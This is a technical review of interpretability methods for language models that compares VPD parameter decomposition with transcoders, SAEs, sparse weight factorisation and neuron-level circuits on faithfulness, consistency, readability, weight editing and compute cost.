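VPD's lead disappears when transcoders are tested in the same mode they were trained in. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, transcoders trained on clean inputs raise the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. End-to-end transcoders do 3 to 20 times worse in a mode they weren't trained in, and cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern, while VPD's results hardly change between modes.

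### Why the mismatch matters

A replacement that computed the same function as the original MLP would work equally well in every mode, so a large gap between modes suggests that the replacement has learned a different function.

Suppose the original model's first layer passes on x and its second layer doubles its input, so the output is 2x. The first transcoder wrongly returns 0.8x. If the second transcoder trains on this faulty input, it can learn to multiply by 2.5, and the pair then returns exactly 2x. But if the second transcoder receives the correct input, it returns 2.5x, because it has learned to compensate for the first transcoder's error, which the original second layer doesn't do.

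Braun and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end transcoders rely on this kind of compensation, and they attribute VPD's higher loss in matched tests to avoiding it. VPD is less able to compensate because its masked matrices are built from pieces of the original matrices and feed the same neurons.

Braun and colleagues note that VPD's training could also explain its stability. That training masks random sets of matrices by random amounts, which creates conditions much like all three modes, whereas the transcoders were trained in only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture of modes might be stable too, and testing this would show how much of VPD's advantage comes from using the weights and how much from more varied training. The existing result is good evidence against transcoders trained end to end in a single mode, but weaker evidence against transcoders in general.

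Another test of faithfulness is how closely a method reproduces the model's hidden activations. VPD isn't trained to match them, but under random masks its average squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version that was. By contrast, an end-to-end SAE could give good predictions while changing the later activations a great deal.

### Does a larger dictionary split the parts?

For this question, Braun and colleagues count a subcomponent as "live" if it activates at least once per million tokens. By this count, the decomposition has roughly 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents, compared with 9,972 when "live" is defined by average importance.

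VPD had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents whether it was run with half, one, two or four times the original number of subcomponents, and its accuracy and sparsity stayed about the same. By contrast, when Braun and colleagues enlarged the transcoders' dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all of the extra latents came into use.

To see whether the new latents were fragments of old ones, they compared output directions between the smallest and largest versions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the large one. The figure for VPD was 2.7% with the same eightfold increase.

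The 2.7% is weaker evidence than the constant live count because it depends on matching directions between runs, and VPD's directions vary so much that many have no match above 0.5, let alone two. But the constant count shows only that extra capacity doesn't cause more splitting. If VPD's penalties favour splitting one mechanism into ten subcomponents, one for each digit, they will do so at every capacity.

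### Agreement between runs

Braun and colleagues also trained each method with five random seeds to see how well the results agreed, as others had done for SAEs. For each direction found with one seed, they took the highest cosine similarity to any direction found with another, then averaged these similarities.

| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
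| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Transcoder, end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, end to end | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

Ordinary transcoders do much better than VPD here. The training target may be part of the reason, since both kinds of transcoder agree less when trained end to end. Their small size may also help. These transcoders had only about 4,000 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs fell as the dictionary grew.

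For whole subcomponents, the average best-match similarity was 0.28, up from 0.01 before training, so VPD does find something repeatable. This measure is stricter because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions.

Some disagreement is harmless, because a rank-two mechanism can be split into two subcomponents in many equally valid ways. Grouping the subcomponents should remove that ambiguity, but it raised the average only to 0.32. The grouping wasn't carefully tuned, so arbitrary splits could still explain the disagreement.

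Braun and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they value faithfulness above consistency. That is reasonable, since SAEs could agree perfectly on latents for red squares even if the model never uses those latents. But if many decompositions are equally faithful, the claim that a particular VPD run has found *the* mechanisms of a model is weaker.

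### Are the parts readable?

Braun and colleagues measured readability by intruder detection, the same odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used, in which guessing scores 20%.

VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained the usual way and better than transcoders trained end-to-end. This holds only if you ignore importance scores below 0.1, and including them lowers VPD's result sharply. Braun and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

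### One behaviour across several heads

Transcoders replace MLPs, and researchers have had trouble extending such methods to attention. VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way it decomposes other weight matrices. A query or key matrix contains the weights for all of a layer's heads, so a single subcomponent can act in several heads.

This makes it possible to break down the score that decides how much position t attends to an earlier position t′. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score in head h is

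$$Z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)\,\big(\mathbf{u}^h_c\cdot R_{t-t'}\,\mathbf{u}^h_{c'}\big)\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t'})$$

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and measures how strongly a pair of subcomponents interacts in each head at each distance.

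Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model it is one of the six heads in the second layer and gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Braun and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent interact strongly at short distances in that head and several others. Removing that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

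The removal is the important evidence, because subcomponents span all the heads by construction and finding weights in several heads would therefore prove little. Someone who studied one head at a time would probably have attributed the behaviour to a single head and missed the contribution of the others.

These two subcomponents matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so VPD can find parts that are almost always in use, even though it penalizes frequently used ones. Several circuits all used on every token would be much harder to separate.

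The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, mostly at longer distances. This interaction draws attention back to the last boundary in the text. Different heads do this over different ranges. Braun and colleagues can describe where the attention goes, but they haven't traced how later layers use the information it brings.

### Small circuits that look right

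Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that matter most to single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. If the search only requires the chosen subcomponents to produce "her", six are enough, and they raise its probability to 0.895. The six form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female through the last layer's attention, and the other promotes pronouns in response to the verb "lost".

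This circuit does better than the full model, which is a warning sign. When Braun and colleagues searched for damaging masks on the subcomponents left out of the circuit, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Requiring robustness to such masks gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents. Even with that circuit, the search lowered the probability to 0.443, so the circuit is still incomplete.

A second example shows why the larger circuits are more trustworthy. The model has to close an angle bracket, and gives the right token a probability of 0.547. Removing certain second-layer attention subcomponents from the full model reduces this to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit has nearly the same effect under damaging masks, reducing the probability to 0.021. When the masks equal the importance scores, the probability stays at about 1, which would suggest that these subcomponents don't matter.

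Drori found failures similar to VPD's in circuits from weight-sparse models, and Braun and colleagues suspect that the problem affects much of the research that looks for small circuits by masking.

The two pathways contain real causes, since removing one subcomponent of the first pathway changes the full model's top prediction to "his". But the links in these circuits come from gradients, which measure how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a given prompt but don't identify the function that connects them. Circuits made from transcoder latents have the same limitation.

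### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really is a working part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues chose one in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o". They kept the direction that the subcomponent reads and replaced the direction it writes:

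$$\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top} \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{o}}{\|\mathbf{o}\|}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

Here **o** is the output vector for the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the sign of this subcomponent's activation, which is negative on emoticons.

The edit worked, but LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method, often worked better. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the edit did.

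Braun and colleagues say they picked a task that suited VPD, and that this was the first editing technique they tried. But they also used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, so LoRA had some help from VPD. The edit shows that the subcomponent has roughly the role its description implies, but not that VPD is the better editing tool.

A later Goodfire post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, has a stronger result from the same model and decomposition. The experiment trained a single number, the strength of one subcomponent labelled as German, to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training on about four tokens of German text reduced the model to chance on German with little damage to English, while LoRA needed 32.

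The edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although nothing in the training protected them. LoRA usually damaged both, even when restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent. Both methods damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent isn't specific to German. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents harmed other languages too, and LoRA outperformed it as the amount of German text increased. The author noticed the problem because most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general.

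The post's author concedes that the small number of tokens is partly misleading, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. A commenter asked whether an SAE would have done as well. The author hadn't tested this and wasn't sure what the equivalent edit would be, since an SAE's directions aren't parts of the weights.

### Results from other groups

Christensen and Smith (2025), who were not on the original team, made the first attempt on a standard language model in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They used SPD, the version with random masks only, and first changed how it predicts importance. SPD's original importance network scored each position separately, so it would give the same score to both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". They added a small attention step so that the score could depend on context.

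One test of SPD used a two-layer toy model with a known solution. A special token appears twice in the input, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. The model can do this only by marking that token in the first layer and retrieving it in the second. SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first layer's value matrix. It found 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. This is the expected circuit, although the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original model's.

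Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. SPD used 96 subcomponents in total. Suppressing the directions of one or two subcomponents in the first MLP greatly reduced the probability of the right sport in one sentence and had little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

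These edits suggest that the directions are involved in recalling the facts, but don't establish that the facts are stored there. Christensen and Smith note that earlier research found you can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it. Two sentences also constrain a decomposition very weakly. Christensen and Smith saw that unused parts could take on new computations and added losses that mask only some of the layers to discourage this, but they didn't search for damaging masks.

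The closest thing to an independent test of VPD is less favourable. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix from each of three larger models. On an MLP matrix from Gemma 2 2B, VPD scored 0.20 on intruder detection, no better than guessing. Its parts were also redundant. On average, two parts were both active on 44% of the tokens where at least one of them was active.

Their own method, ASPD, scored 0.62 with an overlap of 3%. It combines an SAE with a parameter decomposition. A single encoder chooses about 32 active entries per token, and these have two jobs. They rebuild the residual stream **r**, as in an SAE, and they switch on rank-one parts that have to reproduce the output **y** of the chosen matrix:

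$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\|^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{c\ \mathrm{active}} \mathbf{u}_c(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Cao and colleagues think VPD struggles in deeper models because its training signal travels back from the final output through the later layers. Adding the first term of their loss to VPD made its parts more readable and less redundant, though still worse than ASPD's. If they are right, the problem is in how VPD is trained and might be fixable.

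The test is limited evidence about VPD because it covers only single matrices, whereas VPD normally decomposes all of them together, and because VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. ASPD's parts are easier to read, but they don't have to meet the standard of faithfulness that VPD was designed for. They don't have to add up to the original weights, and the unneeded ones don't have to be removable in any combination.

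## Are weight-based methods cheaper?

Parameter decomposition has so far required far more compute than the activation-based methods its developers hope to improve on. Some other weight-based methods require very little compute, but they either cover only single neurons or matrices or depend on an already trained dictionary.

A method may also need little text but a lot of computation on each token, or it may find its parts quickly but then need a second language model to label thousands of them. And a method that needs few resources for one matrix may still need a lot for a whole network.

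### What the VPD run took

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer language model for 400,000 steps, with 64 sequences of 512 tokens in each:

$$400{,}000 \times 64 \times 512 \approx 13.1\ \text{billion tokens}$$

VPD used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the roughly 52 billion used to train the model itself and 26 times the 500 million used to train the transcoders it was compared with.

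VPD also uses more computation per token. Each step runs the original model once and the masked model forwards and backwards four times, once with random masks and three times to search for damaging ones. The masked model is larger than the original because its 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million parameters, while the matrices they replace contain 28 million. The importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the whole language model.

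Vigouroux and Sharkey give simple rules for estimating the total. Each weight costs two arithmetic operations per token on the way forwards, and the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. With VPD's published settings, the rules give these figures:

| Part of a VPD step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Original model, forwards | 0.14 billion |
| Importance network, forwards and backwards | 3.3 billion |
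| Masked model, four times forwards and backwards | 3.9 billion |
| Total | 7.4 billion |

Over 13.1 billion tokens, that comes to about 10²⁰ operations. Training the language model took about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ by the same rules, so decomposing it took more than four times as much computation as training it. A set of four ordinary transcoders takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations with 4,000 latents each, or 6.6 × 10¹⁷ with 32,000. VPD took well over 100 times as much as the larger set. These rough estimates leave out the smaller steps and how efficiently each method uses its hardware, but including them is unlikely to eliminate a difference this large.

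VPD's wider coverage explains little of the difference in compute. Unlike ordinary transcoders, VPD covers attention as well as the MLPs, but the attention matrices hold only a third of the weights it decomposed. Most of the compute goes to predicting which parts matter on each token and testing those predictions. The testing would be hard to drop because it also rules out lookup tables.

One run used 13.1 billion tokens, but a shorter one might have done nearly as well. However, a single run is rarely enough. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively, and each trial takes more computation.

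Weight-based methods don't make labelling cheaper either. For each of the 10,000 most frequently used subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues collected up to 30 passages of 41 tokens, along with statistics on the tokens involved, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write an eight-word label. The passages alone come to about 12 million tokens. The model they studied has 12,288 MLP neurons, so labelling every neuron in the same way would have cost about as much.

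### What the earlier versions cost

VPD still needs far less memory than APD, the first version of parameter decomposition, would have needed on the same model. Each APD part is as large as the network, so ten thousand parts for 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers, more than a terabyte at four bytes each. APD might need fewer parts, since one part can do the work of several subcomponents, but even a thousand would take 28 billion numbers.

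APD's scores would also take a lot of compute. They depend on how every output changes with the weights, and calculating this directly requires a separate gradient for each output. A toy network may have 100 outputs, but this language model has 50,277, one for each token in its vocabulary.

SPD solved the memory problem by using rank-one subcomponents. But its loss for masking one matrix at a time needs a separate run for each matrix, which would be 24 runs per step on this model. VPD replaces these runs with a single run that masks a random selection of matrices.

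### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version of VPD decomposes only the weights the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, so it needs fewer subcomponents and a smaller importance network.

They first measured the savings on the toy network that seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. A full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and about 2,500 training steps. Targeting only three of the functions required just five subcomponents per matrix and about 500 steps.

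They then targeted CSS code in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, which took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The run still used 3.3 billion tokens, a quarter of VPD's total, split evenly between CSS and ordinary text. The rest of the reduction came from training fewer subcomponents (6,584 instead of 38,912) and using an importance network about a tenth as large.

The run found 1,638 subcomponents in use, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition. To check them, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the model with only these subcomponents. Its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. In every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English text the model tended to predict "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. For example, one responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and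 removing it damages the model's predictions on CSS without affecting other languages.

Targeting CSS takes 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model, a large saving for someone who only wants to understand CSS. But CSS is a narrow subject, and about 14 such runs would use as much compute as the full decomposition. Targeting also requires someone to decide in advance which inputs to study, so it is poorly suited to finding unexpected behaviour.

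The method is more useful as an early way to study larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to a 12-layer model with three times as many weights outside its vocabulary matrices, using two Python prompts and about 250 million tokens of ordinary text. They found 248 subcomponents, including some that handle only "import numpy as" or only "import pandas as".

They took two pairs of these subcomponents and swapped the directions they write, adjusting the strengths to match. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than removing the subcomponents would be, because the decomposition wasn't trained to withstand such a swap. They chose the two pairs beforehand and tried no others, so they didn't pick the result from many attempts. However, short memorised phrases are among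 the easiest things to edit.

### Factorising a matrix with little or no text

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), the method that Yan and colleagues used to replace GPT-2's matrices with pairs of sparse ones, needs far less text. It looks for sparse matrices A and B whose product gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix W:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\|\mathbf{h}W-\mathbf{h}AB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}$$

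Here **h** is a row of activations entering the matrix. The algorithm improves A while holding B fixed and keeps only A's largest entries, then does the same for B. It repeats this 40 times for GPT-2. The text affects the result only through the average of **h**ᵀ**h**, a table of how strongly each pair of input dimensions varies together. A few thousand tokens seem enough to estimate this table well.

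Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP output matrix in several models and compared SWD with transcoders and a modified VPD. The table shows how much text each method used to reach roughly the same loss.

| Model | SWD | Transcoders | Modified VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens | 2.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 tokens | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2,048 tokens | 67–134 million | 200 million |

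The comparison counts only text, so it leaves out SWD's computation on the matrices. It also suits SWD unusually well because a single matrix is a linear map, which SWD is given at the start but a transcoder has to learn from examples. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2, SWD still needed only 16,384 tokens, compared with 6.3 million for a transcoder, but its advantage in finding small circuits became less consistent.

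The VPD results fit Cao and colleagues' view that training on the model's final output holds the original VPD back, which may be one reason parameter decomposition needs so much text. The modified version instead learns to match the output of the matrix it replaces. On GPT-2, the original version never reached a comparable loss, even after 1.6 billion tokens. But the modified version also has an easier task, since it has to reproduce the output only when the masks equal the importance scores.

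SWD can also run without any text. This zero-data version minimises the squared difference between W and AB, treating all input directions as equally important. When SWD does use text, if the activations are typically ten times as large along one direction as along another, an error in the weights for the first direction counts 100 times as much as the same error for the second.

The zero-data version stays closer to the original weights than the version that used text, but it harms the model's predictions more when few entries remain. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original GPT-2 matrix, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the other. In a less sparse version, three units still preserved 96% of the model's score on a task about Python documentation, while a task about gendered pronouns gave the weakest results.

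SWD takes little compute partly because its goal is less ambitious. It limits the number of connections but not the number of units active on a token. When Yan and colleagues halved the number of nonzero entries in the GPT-2 matrix, each of its 768 units still had about 1,500 connections on average, and all the units could be active at once. Unlike an SAE or VPD, SWD isn't designed to explain each token with a small share of its parts.

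There is also little evidence that the units are readable. Yan and colleagues looked closely at six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, using labels written by a language model. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers accept that a different sample of text or a different limit on connections could produce different units.

### Saving on text or on labels

ROTATE separates a neuron's weight vector into groups of related tokens without using text or running the model, but it still takes computation. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches for each weight vector, and every step of a search multiplies a candidate vector by the output vocabulary matrix, which has about 590 million entries in Gemma 2 2B. That model has roughly 240,000 MLP neurons, so covering one input vector and one output vector for each would take about 24 million searches. Describing the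 groups in words also required text and model runs, since Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model examples drawn from 2 million tokens of recorded activations.

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, reduces the work of labeling transcoder latents. It describes them without a second language model or a large body of text, but it still requires trained transcoders.

The modified SAEs that use later layers or an MLP's weights need more compute than ordinary SAEs but less than VPD. An ordinary SAE can learn from stored activations, so the language model has to process each text only once, and only as far as the chosen layer. An end-to-end SAE has to run the later layers forwards and backwards at every training step, because their input changes as the SAE learns. A gradient SAE needs only one backward pass through the later layers for each text, because its gradients come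 from the original model and can be stored with the activations.

Jacobian SAEs use two dictionaries and calculate the links between their active latents on every token, but the calculation involves the weights of only one MLP. None of the three methods needs anything like VPD's importance network, so they should require much less extra compute than VPD.

### The model's own neurons

The dictionary that takes the least compute to obtain is the model's own set of neurons. They are defined by the model's weights, need no extra training, and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers have mostly avoided them because so many respond to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this also makes neurons a poor basis for circuits.

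The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which it has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, "does" should score higher than "do". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons by importance using 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept only the top neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' scores remained on 40 new pairs.

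About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the difference, and removing those neurons destroyed almost all of it. This made neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the dimensions of the MLP's output as neurons, after the output matrix had mixed the actual neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special role that the output dimensions don't have.

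The rest of the improvement came from RelP, a better way of ranking neurons. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by a gradient calculated with certain parts of the model treated as constants. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function x · sigmoid(x). At x = 1, its value is 0.73 and its true slope is 0.93. RelP holds the sigmoid fixed at 0.73, which makes the slope 0.73, so the input times the slope equals the function's value. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the method Arora and colleagues used at first, and it gave better results for neurons.

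They also traced how the model answers two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because a neuron that is essential for choosing a verb may also respond to many unrelated things elsewhere. A researcher would have to work out which role matters in each case. The verb sentences also follow simple templates, and circuits that pass this kind of test can still misrepresent the full model, as Drori found with weight-sparse transformers. But the result weakens the case for training a dictionary just to get small circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work weakens it further, since keeping only a layer's strongest neurons reproduced the model's predictions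 better than a transcoder did.

### The costs side by side

The table lists the main figures. The computation figures for VPD and its transcoders are the rough estimates given above, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Text used to find the parts | Computation | Numbers trained | Labelling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, four-layer model | 13.1 billion tokens | 10²⁰ operations | 660 million | Language model | All attention and MLP matrices |
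| Targeted VPD, same model | 3.3 billion tokens | About 7% of VPD's | 70 million | Some parts inspected by hand | Parts used on CSS |
| Targeted VPD, 12-layer model | 250 million tokens | — | — | — | Parts used on two prompts |
| APD, toy networks | — | — | One copy of the network per part | — | Whole network |
| Transcoders, four-layer model | 500 million tokens | 1.4–6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations | 25–200 million | — | MLPs |
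| SWD, GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens, or none | — | 1.2 million | — | One MLP matrix |
| SWD with further training, GPT-2 small | 20.6 million tokens | — | 27 million | — | All attention and MLP matrices |
| ROTATE | None | 50 searches per weight vector | One vector per search | Language model and activating text | Sampled MLP neurons |
| WeightLens | None beyond the transcoders' | Short runs to check tokens | None beyond the transcoders' | No language model | Latents tied to particular tokens |
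| End-to-end SAEs | — | Later layers run at every step | — | — | One layer |
| Gradient SAEs | — | One backward pass per text | — | — | One layer |
| Jacobian SAEs | — | Links calculated on every token | — | — | One MLP |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 300 sentence pairs per task | One backward pass per pair | None | — | MLP neurons |
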